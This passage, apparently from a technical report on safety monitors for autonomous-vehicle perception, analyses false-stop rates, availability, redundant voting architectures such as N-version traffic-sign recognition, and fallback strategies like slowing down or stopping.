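This is about one in 1,100 hours. But the system responds more slowly to real failures. Five frames take half a second, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time.

The delay is longer if the monitor catches only some of the bad frames. Suppose the detector has failed completely and the monitor rejects 80% of its outputs, independently from frame to frame. The average wait for five rejections in a row is about 10 frames, or 20 metres. A rule that responds to any four rejections in five frames would act sooner, but at a false-rejection rate of 3% it would cause a false stop roughly every 9 hours.

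While the vehicle waits, it relies on older information. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that a perception component is safe, gives an example in which tracking software keeps a record of a car ahead until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. At 10 frames a second, a crash with a stopped car becomes possible only after braking has lapsed for another five frames, so it takes at least 14 misses. A tracker cannot help with a pedestrian the detector has never picked up.

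The vehicle can also begin with a mild response, such as easing off the throttle, and brake hard only if the rejections continue. Short false alarms are less dangerous to traffic behind. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated in *MTBF Model for AVs* that hard braking at 130 km/h for a one-second false alarm can cause a severe collision only when the following vehicle is less than 20 metres behind.

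### Why neighbouring frames fail together

The figure of 1,100 hours is far too optimistic, because neighbouring frames are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If glare or an oddly shaped truck caused the first rejection, it is probably still there in the next frame.

Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. In an example from *The missing link*, rain may disturb each laser scan separately, while a car with an unusual reflective surface causes the same error in every scan. Assuming that misses are independent and occur in 6.7% of frames, the paper puts the chance of at least 14 misses in a 55-frame approach at about 1 in 87,000. But if the detector missed one car in every thousand in every frame, the chance would be at least 1 in 1,000, nearly 90 times as high. The independence assumption is reasonable for typical cars, as *The missing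 link* acknowledges, but not for unusual ones.

A simple way to include this dependence is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of switching state depends only on the current state. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used one to simulate a detector that loses sight of the vehicle ahead. For the monitor in the example, let s be the chance that another false rejection follows a false rejection. If the overall rate stays at 3%, then:

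false stops per hour = 1,080 × (1 − s) × s⁴

The product of the first two factors is the number of runs of rejections in an hour, and s⁴ is the share of those runs that last at least five frames.

| Chance that another rejection follows (s) | Average length of a run | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 1.03 frames | One in about 1,200 hours |
| 12% | 1.14 frames | One in 5 hours |
| 22% | 1.28 frames | One every 30 minutes |
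| 50% | 2 frames | One every 1.8 minutes |

(The top row differs slightly from the earlier figure because it counts a run of six or more rejections only once.)

The false rejection rate is 3% in every row. Raising s from 3% to 12% barely changes the average length of a run but makes false stops more than 200 times as frequent. Real runs probably vary even more in length, with many single rejections and a few runs that last through a whole bank of fog.

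The length of a gap also matters more for safety than the number of gaps. When Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle, the share of runs without a collision stopped improving once the detector found that vehicle in about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short enough.

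Engineers should therefore count false stops directly, from continuous recordings. Xiong and colleagues merge consecutive alarms into one event, and call it false if the planned path does not come too close to another road user during the event or in the next three seconds. When they allowed one false event every two minutes, their best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. They had only 50 minutes of test driving, which they note is too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour.

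Even if no false stop occurs in testing, an engineer must test for about three times the claimed interval between false stops to be 95% confident in the claim. Claiming no more than one false stop in 5 hours takes about 15 hours of representative driving, and claiming no more than one in 1,100 hours takes about 3,300. Simulation can supply some of these hours. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) used 155 simulated routes, each with three versions of the traffic, to count how often a car braked hard unnecessarily and how often it failed to brake when it should have. The experiment compared detectors, but the same two counts would work for monitors.

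### From stops to availability

Once engineers know the rate of false stops, they can calculate availability:

availability = time between stops / (time between stops + recovery time)

The time between stops is the average running time from one stop to the next, and recovery time is how long the vehicle takes to return to normal service. One false stop every 5 hours, with 3 minutes' recovery, gives an availability of 5 / 5.05, or 99.0%. One every half hour, with the same recovery time, gives 0.5 / 0.55, or 90.9%. Over a 12-hour day, the vehicle loses about 7 minutes in the first case and 65 minutes in the second. In the Markov example, the whole difference comes from raising s from 12% to 22%.

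Longer recoveries reduce availability as much as more frequent stops do. One stop in 5 hours with 30 minutes' recovery also gives 90.9% availability. The average recovery time can be misleading because a few long stops often account for most of it. If nine stops in ten last 1 minute and the tenth lasts 30 minutes, the average is 3.9 minutes and the long stops account for 77% of the lost time.

Some gaps in the output cause no stop because the vehicle does not need the output at that moment. To estimate how often perception errors cause collisions, Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of errors by the probability of a traffic situation in which such an error would cause a crash, separately for each speed range and type of driving. The same method works for stops. If a road-sign reader has two long gaps an hour, but the car is near a relevant sign only a quarter of the time, the car will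 stop about once every two hours.

The formula counts a vehicle as fully available even if it is moving at half speed. In the test with the obstacle beside the lane, the cars with a safety layer that did finish took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds without the layer, so they provided the service at about 70% of its normal pace. Comparing journey times with and without the monitor captures slowing as well as stopping.

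A monitor can also save time if it ends attempts that were going to fail anyway. *RESCUE* compares this saving with the time lost to false alarms for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. One real monitor had a break-even rate of 1.01% but interrupted 7.25% of these attempts, so the robot would have finished its tasks sooner without it.

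The robot arms failed in 11% to 14% of attempts. Dangerous failures are much rarer in a working vehicle, and the break-even rate falls with the failure rate. A vehicle monitor will therefore almost never save more time than it loses. The reason to use one has to be the harm it prevents, which the *RESCUE* calculation leaves out.

### Planned and unplanned loss

A false stop is an unplanned loss of service. An operator also loses service by design when it does not run vehicles in conditions outside their operational design domain, such as heavy rain, certain roads or darkness. Passengers can plan around a service that does not run at night, but they still have to travel some other way.

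Suppose a shuttle is meant to run for 100 hours, 20 of them in rain. It has one false stop every 10 hours in dry weather and one every half hour in rain, and each takes 3 minutes to clear.

| Policy | Planned loss | Unplanned loss | Hours of service | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in all weather | 0 hours | 2.2 hours | 97.8 | 44 |
| Stay in when it rains | 20 hours | 0.4 hours | 79.6 | 8 |

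Suspending service when it rains avoids 36 false stops of three minutes each but loses about 18 hours of service, or half an hour for each stop avoided. To justify this, the operator needs a reason other than lost time, such as the detector making too many dangerous errors in rain or a stopped shuttle blocking other traffic.

The published availability also depends on what the operator counts as required time. If it counts only dry hours, the shuttle that does not run in rain has an availability of 99.5%, even though passengers cannot use it for a fifth of the week's service. Reporting planned and unplanned losses separately prevents an operator from improving its figures by narrowing the operational design domain.

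Ideally, Salvi and colleagues would like the detector to be reliable enough inside its domain to need no monitor. All loss of service would then be planned.

Planning around an excluded condition also requires advance warning. If rain is excluded and begins halfway through a journey, the vehicle has to make an unplanned stop, and every other vehicle in the area probably stops at the same time.

### How one stop delays other vehicles

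The availability of a single vehicle doesn't measure the delay to the vehicles behind it. If driverless trains run every 3 minutes and must stay at least 2 minutes apart, each train has 1 minute of slack. When one stops for 3 minutes, the next is 2 minutes late and the one after that is 1 minute late, so the total delay is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 train-minutes. A 10-minute stop causes a total delay of 10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 55 train-minutes.

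Long stops are therefore much worse than short ones on a busy line. Ten 3-minute stops spread over several hours cause 60 train-minutes of delay, while one 30-minute stop causes 465. The stopped train's availability is the same in both cases. On such a line, a designer should accept a few more short stops if that avoids a long one. When trains run only every 10 minutes, a 3-minute stop delays no other train.

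Something similar happens on roads where drivers cannot overtake. Suppose 10 vehicles a minute use a lane that can carry 30, and a robotaxi blocks it for 3 minutes. A queue of 30 vehicles forms and takes another 1.5 minutes to clear. The total delay is 67.5 vehicle-minutes, and the robotaxi's own 3 minutes make up less than a twentieth of it. If the robotaxi has to wait 30 minutes for help, the total is 100 times as large, or more than 110 vehicle-hours, unless drivers find another route.

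## Using redundancy to withhold less often

When a monitor withholds the output of the only model, the vehicle has nothing to use in its place. A second model or sensor may supply the missing answer or correct a wrong one. Unlike moving a threshold, redundancy can therefore reduce both errors and lost service, but only if the models make different mistakes.

### Three models and a yes/no question

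Suppose three models each judge whether the track ahead is clear. Each is wrong for 2% of images, and their errors are independent. The designer could release the majority's answer, which is wrong if two or three of the models are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.118%

Three yes/no answers always contain a majority, so this system never withholds an output. If the designer instead requires all three models to agree, the released answer is wrong for only 0.02³, or 0.0008%, of images. But the system then withholds its output for the 5.88% of images on which the models disagree.

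Majority voting makes fewer errors than a single model without reducing coverage. To match its 0.118% error rate, a single model would have to withhold 1.88% of its outputs, even with a perfect monitor. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority does trade availability for reliability, because it withholds 49 correct outputs for each error it removes.

A designer who cares mainly about missed obstacles could have the system report an obstacle whenever any model does. If each model misses 2% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear images, the system misses only 0.0008% of obstacles but raises a false alarm on 5.88% of clear images. The train then brakes about as often as it would if the system withheld outputs, even though the system never does.

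### Errors that all the models share

Now suppose half of each model's errors are shared. On 1% of images, perhaps because of glare, all three models are wrong. On the rest, each model is wrong independently about 1.01% of the time, which keeps its overall error at 2%.

| Rule | Wrong, independent errors | Withheld, independent errors | Wrong, half shared | Withheld, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
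| One model | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Two models must agree | 0.04% | 3.92% | 1.01% | 1.98% |
| Majority of three | 0.118% | 0% | 1.03% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 0.0008% | 5.88% | 1.00% | 2.97% |

No vote can bring the error rate below 1%, because the models all give the same wrong answer on the images with glare. Adding more models with the same weakness doesn't help. Requiring unanimity now withholds 98 correct outputs for each error it removes, and lowers the error rate only from 1.03% to 1.00%.

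Removing the last 1% requires information that the models don't have. An input check might recognise the glare, or a laser scanner might still detect the obstacle.

### Two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three channels

Conventional transport control uses the same voting rules. In a two-out-of-two system, two channels each compute a command, and the system acts only if the commands match. A two-out-of-three system acts on any two matching commands, so it can keep operating after one channel fails. Khokhar and colleagues note that many transport standards require components to check themselves, usually by comparing the outputs of redundant hardware.

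The choice between the two arrangements greatly affects availability. Suppose each channel works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent. Two-out-of-two needs both channels, so it is available 99.8% of the time, less than a single channel. Two-out-of-three is available 99.9997% of the time.

These systems usually run equivalent programs on the same inputs, so a mismatch means something has broken, and the controller can shut out the faulty channel. Learned models also disagree when all the hardware is working. At ten images a second, the three independent models above would disagree about 2,100 times an hour. A controller that permanently shut out a model after one disagreement would have no models left within seconds.

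Identical copies of one network protect against a broken processor, but they all make the same mistakes on the same image. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests using different types of model, or training the same type on different data or from different starting values. *Towards using ML in critical applications*, from Budapest University of Technology and Economics, describes another option, in which a learned channel and a conventional one process the same input and the system stops if their outputs differ too much.

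### Four ways to combine the answers

Voting generalises to any number of models. Under a k-out-of-n rule, the system releases an answer if at least k of the n models agree on it. With more than two labels, the models may not reach even a simple majority, because three models can give three different answers.

Weighted voting gives more influence to models with better records. With three models and fixed weights, any two that agree still outvote the third if every weight is below half of the total, so the weights matter only when all three answers differ. If one weight is above half, that model decides every case.

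Soft voting avoids this by adding up the weighted probabilities that the models give to each label. Suppose the weights are 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13. The first model gives label A a probability of 0.6, and the other two each give label B a probability of 0.9. A scores 0.34 and B scores at least 0.39, so B wins because the two models that favour it are more confident, despite their lower weights. Soft voting depends on the probabilities being reasonably well calibrated.

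Recovery blocks use the models in sequence. If the first model's monitor withholds its output, the system tries the next model, and it withholds an answer only if every model's output is withheld. Suppose model A withholds 10% of outputs, and model B releases an answer for 60% of those inputs, with 5% of its answers wrong. Coverage rises from 90% to 96%, and error per input rises by 0.3 percentage points. Loosening A's threshold could also raise coverage to 96%, but if A were wrong on 15% of the added inputs, error would rise by 0.9 points. A recovery block is worth having only if the later models do better on the difficult inputs than the first model would.

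The order of the models also matters. Khokhar and colleagues advise starting with models that make few errors, even if they withhold many outputs, and ending with models that rarely withhold. If the first model rarely withholds an output, the others will hardly ever run.

Stacking replaces the fixed voting rule with another classifier, which learns how to combine the models' answers and trust scores. It can learn, for example, that one model is reliable only when another gives the same answer.

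### The Florence comparison of nine architectures

Khokhar and colleagues described nine architectures for withholding outputs and tested seven of them. They left out watchdog timers, which look for unusually fast or slow answers, because normal timing depends on the hardware. They also left out self-checking classifiers, because common software libraries don't supply the necessary trust measures.

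The tests used three tabular datasets, covering network attacks, faults in a metro system and software errors, and three image datasets, covering flowers, facial expressions and food. The researchers used half of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. To create unknown inputs, they removed some types of attack and fault from the training data and altered some of the test images. Unknown inputs made up 20% of the test images and of the network records, 12% of the metro records and 8% of the software records.

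Three of the architectures use a single main classifier. An input check runs a second classifier on the input, an output check withholds answers with a probability below 0.8, and a safety wrapper withholds an answer if either check fails. In a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, Khokhar reports choosing 0.8 after trying thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

The table shows results for two of the five main classifiers used on tabular data. The first figure in each cell is the share of wrong outputs withheld. The second, calculated from the published scores, is the share of correct outputs withheld.

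| Main classifier and data | Input check | Output check | Safety wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, network attacks | 79% / 14% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 79% / 14% |
| Random forest, metro faults | 99.8% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.1% |
| Random forest, software errors | 70% / 2% | 10% / 2% | 78% / 5% |
| Logistic regression, network attacks | 21% / 23% | 93% / 52% | 94% / 65% |
| Logistic regression, metro faults | 84% / 0.1% | 12% / 4% | 92% / 5% |
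| Logistic regression, software errors | 38% / 2% | 25% / 9% | 56% / 9% |

The metro result was near-perfect because the input check withheld all the unknown records, and nearly all of the random forest's errors must have been on those records. They made up 12% of the test data, and the random forest was wrong on 12.6% of the data. In an earlier version of the study, Khokhar and colleagues describe the input check as a classifier that separates familiar inputs from unknown ones. Such a classifier normally learns from examples of both, so it might do much worse on a fault that nobody has recorded.

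On images, output checks caught more errors than input checks but also withheld more correct outputs. Averaged over the three datasets, the DenseNet network with an input check withheld 3.2% of its outputs and released wrong answers for 18.1% of inputs. With an output check, it withheld 32.7% and released wrong answers for 5.1%. It released correct answers for 78.7% of inputs with the input check and 62.2% with the output check.

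The other four architectures combine several classifiers, each with its own monitor. The researchers built two recovery blocks for each type of data, and the second version added a model that rarely or never withholds. The next table gives the range of results on unknown inputs across the datasets.

| Architecture | Unknown tabular records withheld | Unknown images withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | 82–100% | 83–99% |
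| Output check | 0–4% | 26–90% |
| Safety wrapper | 50–98% | 87–100% |
| Recovery blocks | 48–98% | 12–82% |
| Recovery blocks with a final model that nearly always answers | 0% | 11–82% |
| Voting | 82–100% | 25–90% |
| Weighted voting | 49–98% | 80–100% |
| Stacking | 0% | 20–90% |

(The image figures for the input check are hard to reconcile with its overall rejection rate. If one test image in five was unknown and the check withheld at least 83% of those, it must have withheld at least 16% of all outputs, not 3.2%.)

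Voting released the fewest errors overall but also lost some correct outputs. On tabular data, recovery blocks gave about as many correct answers as a random forest without a monitor. The first version also turned many errors into withheld outputs, but fewer than voting did.

Khokhar and colleagues recommend an input check for systems that can tolerate more withheld outputs, and recovery blocks where accuracy is the priority. An input check loses any correct answer that the main model would have given for a discarded image, which is acceptable in a road-sign reader. A recovery block tries further models in sequence to get an answer, which suits a function that cannot wait. But adding a model to the end of the sequence never reduces the number of errors released and may increase it, so voting is a better option for a designer who wants fewer errors.

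Stacking was the only architecture that increased the number of correct answers, and its accuracy on the metro data was nearly perfect. The combining classifier learned that when the others withhold an answer, there is usually a fault, so it answered "fault" in those cases. This works only with two labels, and stacking did poorly on images. If a train's system answered "obstacle" whenever its models were unsure, its coverage would look excellent, but the train would still brake for every doubtful image.

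### Traffic signs and votes weighted by safety

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They used half of the 12,630 test images in a German traffic-sign dataset to set the voting weights and the other half to compare the voting rules.

The weights depend on how dangerous each model's errors are. Reading a 30 speed limit as 80 is a severe error and scores 10, a minor error scores 1, and a harmless one, such as confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing, scores 0. A model's risk is its total score divided by the number of images, and its weight is inversely proportional to its risk. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. Gao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose weights, and it gave the models 0.419, 0.375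 and 0.206, in the same order.

They later repeated the test on a new split of the images, with and without adversarial attacks. The table shows severe and minor errors among about 6,315 images in each split, then the results under an attack that refines its changes to each image over ten rounds.

| Model or vote | Severe / minor errors, first split | Severe / minor errors, second split | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
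|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 / 155 | 33 / 154 | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 20 / 62 | 20 / 72 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 / 27 | 16 / 25 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority | 17 / 56 | 16 / 60 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Hard vote, GPT-4o weights | 15 / 42 | 14 / 46 | 60.9% | 63 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 14 / 47 | 15 / 52 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Soft vote, safety weights | 11 / 24 | 14 / 28 | 62.2% | 48 |

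On the first split, the safety-weighted soft vote made 11 severe errors, compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. On the second split, it made two fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 but three more minor ones. The benefit on ordinary images is therefore small and uncertain. A soft vote with GPT-4o's weights had the highest accuracy on the first split, 98.5%, but made 55 severe or minor errors, while the safety-weighted vote made 35.

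Majority voting among three models was less accurate (97.9%) than EfficientNetB0 alone (98.1%), partly because the system never withheld an output. When all three models disagreed, it used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them.

This choice did much more damage under attack. The hard vote with GPT-4o's weights gives the same answer as the majority vote whenever two models agree, but uses EfficientNetB0's answer when all three differ. This hard vote made 63 severe errors, compared with 338 for the majority vote. Withholding the output whenever all three models differed would have left at most 63 severe errors.

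Even the best vote was wrong on more than a third of the attacked images, because the attack made the models fail on the same images. A weaker attack that changes the image in a single step lowered the safety-weighted soft vote's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On a dataset of Arabic signs, this vote was 93.1% accurate under the stronger attack and made 15 severe errors, while EfficientNetB0 was 92.1% accurate and made 40.

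Comparisons between votes and single models under attack need caution. A hard vote with the safety weights should always give the same prediction as EfficientNetB0, and their results are identical on the unattacked images of the second split. Under attack, however, the vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.5%, so the attacked images or the weights must have differed between the two tests.

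### Measuring how different the models are

Khokhar and colleagues use three measures for a pair of models. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the models' outputs differ, double fault is the share on which both are wrong, and double reject is the share on which both withhold an output.

Disagreement is the least informative measure because a bad model often disagrees with a good one. In the tabular tests, the pairs with the highest disagreement included a classifier with poor accuracy. Double fault is more useful for voting because it measures how many errors a second model cannot expose. Double reject measures how often a recovery block's backup would also fail to answer.

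In the image tests, real models were far from independent. DenseNet and another network, Inception, each had an output check. DenseNet released wrong answers for 5.1% of inputs and Inception for 6.5%, and both were wrong on about 4%. Independent errors would have coincided on roughly 0.3%. DenseNet withheld 32.7% of its outputs and Inception 27.9%, and both withheld on 23%. With Inception as a backup, a system could therefore recover less than a third of the outputs that DenseNet withheld.

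*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. Any vote must score between these two limits. Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, in all 21 possible pairs and all 35 groups of three.

Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors. FCOS and SSD were both wrong on 7.1% of objects (counting false boxes as objects), while two versions of YOLO were both wrong on 14.5%. If the errors had been independent, both figures would have been below 4%. For a third detector, Nagao and Machida recommend choosing one that is rarely right on the same objects as either of the first two. This rule needs care, because a detector that is rarely right on any object would also satisfy it.

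Combining detectors can bring little improvement even when the upper limit is high. With five different detectors, at least one was right on 95.6% of objects, up from 80.6% for a single YOLO detector. But on a standard 0-to-1 score for detection quality, the best vote among the 35 groups of three reached 0.593, while the best single detector scored 0.588. Voting can't determine which detector is right. Keeping every detected box includes the false ones, but real objects are lost if the detectors must be unanimous.

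*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which studies programs written by language models, proposes a direct measure of what redundancy delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (accuracy of the vote − average accuracy of the models) / (accuracy expected with independent errors − average accuracy of the models)

An effectiveness of 1 means voting delivers the full gain expected from independent models. In the earlier example with half of the errors shared, the effectiveness is about 0.52. For the first split of the traffic-sign test, the models' average accuracy was 96.6% and the majority vote reached 97.9%. Independent errors would have given about 99.7%, so the effectiveness is about 0.42. Designers should also compare the vote with the best single model, which was slightly more accurate than the majority vote on this split.

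### What redundancy costs

If each of three models takes 20 milliseconds, running them in sequence takes 60 milliseconds, and running them in parallel needs more hardware. Stacking adds further delay because the combining classifier can start only after all the others finish.

Recovery blocks use less computing time on average. Suppose three models each take 20 milliseconds, the first withholds 10% of its outputs, and the second withholds its output for 70% of the inputs it receives. The average time is 20 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.07 × 20 = 23.4 milliseconds. But the worst case is still 60 milliseconds, and it is most common in fog or other difficult conditions, when the first model withholds most often. The vehicle's computer has to be fast enough for that case. Afrin and Machida (2024) run all the models at the same time in both their voting and recovery-block designs, which avoids the wait but gives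 up the saving in computation.

Redundancy also adds new ways to fail. A fault in the voting software can cause a failure even when all three models are correct. Models that share a processor or power supply can all stop together. If two cameras take their images 50 milliseconds apart, a car moving at 20 m/s travels a metre between the two images, so the software may treat one pedestrian as two.

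Even a small difference in position between cameras can reduce detection accuracy. Nagao and Machida ran the same detector on images from cameras mounted 30 to 60 centimetres to either side of a central one. The detection score fell from 0.522 with the central camera alone to 0.436 with two cameras and at most 0.387 with five. They scored every result against what the central camera could see, which put the others at a disadvantage, but a vehicle that combined bounding boxes without correcting for each camera's position would have the same problem.

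Designers also need to decide what happens when one of three models stops working. The remaining two can't outvote each other, so a system that never withheld an output must now withhold one whenever they disagree. In the example with independent errors, they disagree on 3.9% of images, so a single failed model could take the vehicle from no withheld outputs to more than 1,400 an hour.

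## Deciding what the vehicle does without an output

Extra models and sensors make gaps in the output rarer but cannot eliminate them, so the designer also has to decide what the vehicle does during a gap. The table lists the main fallbacks, ordered from least to most service lost.

| Fallback | Service lost | When it works | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Almost none | The value changes slowly | The scene changes during the gap |
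| Slow down or widen the safety margin | Some speed or road capacity | The danger depends on speed or distance | The vehicle keeps moving towards something it should avoid altogether |
| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes | Someone is free and has time to understand the scene | Many vehicles ask at once |
| Stop | All of it, until the vehicle restarts | There is a safe place to stop | The vehicle blocks other people, or cannot stop at all |

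A vehicle can try the options on the list in order. A shuttle that loses its pedestrian detector might keep using pedestrians' last known positions for 0.3 seconds, then slow to walking pace, ask for help after 5 seconds and pull over if nobody answers within a minute. Every step needs a time limit, or the shuttle could go on using an old value or waiting for an answer indefinitely.

### Holding the last value

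How long the software can safely use an old value depends on how fast the real one can change. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² just as the detector's output disappears, and the software assumes that the car keeps its last known speed. After t seconds, the software places the car ½ × 8 × t² metres too far ahead. The error is 4 cm after 0.1 seconds, 1 metre after 0.5 seconds and 4 metres after 1 second. The software can safely keep a speed limit for much longer because it changes only at a new sign, but a green light can be out of date almost at once.

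How long the software should keep an old value also depends on whether that value is permission to go or an instruction to stop. Continuing to rely on permission to go can cause a crash, so the software should let it expire quickly. It should keep an instruction to stop until it detects a new instruction or a person intervenes, even though this wastes time.

One of two recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed in November 2026 involved a case like this. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software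 appears to have let the vehicle go when it detected no signal.

### Slowing down

A vehicle that can see less far can remain safe by driving more slowly. It has to be able to stop within the distance d that it knows to be clear. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², its highest safe speed v satisfies:

0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5) = d

If rain reduces the clear distance from 60 metres to 30, the highest safe speed falls by about a third, from about 22 m/s (80 km/h) to 15 m/s (54 km/h). Slowing down this way reduces service much less than stopping.

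Slowing down does not help if the hazard is dangerous at any speed. In May 2026, Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo updated its maps and, according to NHTSA, tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars ran. It gave up some service in advance because slowing down was not a safe enough fallback.

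### A fixed limit or a growing margin

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, by Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), compares two basic ways to act on an uncertain measurement. An uncertainty supervisor accepts the model's value if its uncertainty is below a fixed limit, and otherwise replaces it with a worst-case value. A safety margin selector always uses the model's value but adds a margin that grows with the uncertainty, so the vehicle gives up only as much performance as it needs to.

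Each design also has an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation. For instance, the system could accept more uncertainty at very low speed, where a collision would do less harm. Groß and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, warns against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements become inappropriately low.

Their test case is a vehicle following another in a platoon, a closely spaced convoy. Both vehicles travel at speed v, and the follower needs a gap of at least:

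v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_F) − v² / (2 × b_L)

Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b_F is the weakest braking it can rely on, and b_L is the strongest braking the leader might manage. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

A model estimates μ, the friction between the leader's tyres and the road, and b_L is 9.81 × μ. More friction lets the leader stop sooner, so the follower needs more room. Underestimating μ is therefore the dangerous error. Without a model, the designer would have to assume the highest possible value, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

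With v = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_F = 6.4 m/s², the follower needs 33.9 metres to stop and the leader needs 20.4/μ metres. Suppose the model estimates μ at 0.80, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the real friction is higher than the value the system uses.

The supervisor in this example adds a fixed 0.15 to the estimate, which gives 0.95. That meets the one-in-a-million limit only if σ is below about 0.032, and otherwise the supervisor switches to 1.10. The margin selector adds 4.75 × σ, because a normally distributed value has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its mean by more than that. Its result is also capped at 1.10.

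| σ | Supervisor: friction | Supervisor: gap | Margin selector: friction | Margin selector: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 12.4 m | 0.90 | 11.1 m |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 12.4 m | 0.94 | 12.3 m |
| 0.04 | 1.10 | 15.4 m | 0.99 | 13.3 m |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 15.4 m | 1.04 | 14.2 m |
| 0.07 | 1.10 | 15.4 m | 1.10 | 15.4 m |

When σ rises from 0.03 to 0.04, the supervisor's gap jumps by 3 metres and the margin selector's grows by 1 metre. If σ kept crossing the limit, a vehicle with the supervisor would repeatedly drop back and catch up. At σ = 0.07, the model is too uncertain to be useful in either design.

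Groß and colleagues simulated a range of speeds and weather conditions and calculated the average gap for a fast automatic controller and for a human-like reaction time:

| Design | Average gap, ρ = 0.1 s | Average gap, ρ = 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Model with one uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
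| Adaptive supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

Switching from a supervisor to a margin selector saves about 2 metres, while making either design adaptive saves only about 0.3 metres. The best design saves 4.3 metres at both reaction times, which is 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. Groß and colleagues suggest that road capacity could rise by about the same 13% under optimal conditions, but this leaves out vehicle length. With 16-metre trucks, the increase would be just under 10%.

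The simulation's results for slippery roads are probably too optimistic. Its published distances imply that the follower can always brake at about 6.4 m/s², but on snow, where the simulation sets friction at 0.41, no vehicle could brake at more than about 4 m/s². A slippery road would normally lengthen the follower's braking distance as well as the leader's.

Both designs also depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. Checking a one-in-a-million limit directly would take about 3 million independent measurements without an error, so in practice the designer has to trust the assumed shape of the distribution far beyond the range of the data.

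If several uncertain measurements affect the same decision, they have to share the acceptable uncertainty. Splitting an acceptable uncertainty of one in a million equally among four measurements raises the selector's margin only from 4.75 × σ to about 5.03 × σ, but a supervisor would switch to worst-case values more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying one limit to the result, which here is the safe distance.

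A growing margin works only for quantities that have a safe direction, such as distance, speed or friction. Labels such as "pedestrian" and "clear track" have no cautious value between them, so when the label is uncertain, the system has to allow for every label it cannot rule out or use another fallback.

### Handing control to someone in the vehicle

A person can take over only if the vehicle stays safe until they are ready. They have to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand the problem and act. If that takes 5 seconds, a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 100 metres in the meantime.

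In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the emergency when the car was only about 24 metres from the pedestrian, so even an immediate alert would have given the distracted operator almost no time to respond. An alarm at the first radar detection would have left more than 110 metres. The crash shows that a person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road, though we can't tell from one crash how quickly people usually take over.

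Designers can easily overestimate how many accidents a human supervisor will prevent. In their platooning simulation, Groß and colleagues accept ten times as much uncertainty when a driver is supervising the system, which is half the time. This is reasonable only if the driver would prevent about nine in ten of the resulting accidents. But at 70 km/h, a vehicle covers the average gap of 10.36 metres in about 0.53 seconds, and the same paper uses 0.8 seconds for a human-like reaction. A driver who waited to see the leader brake would respond too late. The driver would have to notice beforehand that the gap was too short, which means judging the friction under another vehicle's tyres by eye.

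### How many remote helpers a fleet needs

A driverless vehicle can send a question to a remote helper and wait for the answer. The average number of helpers busy at any moment is:

number of vehicles × length of a request / time between requests

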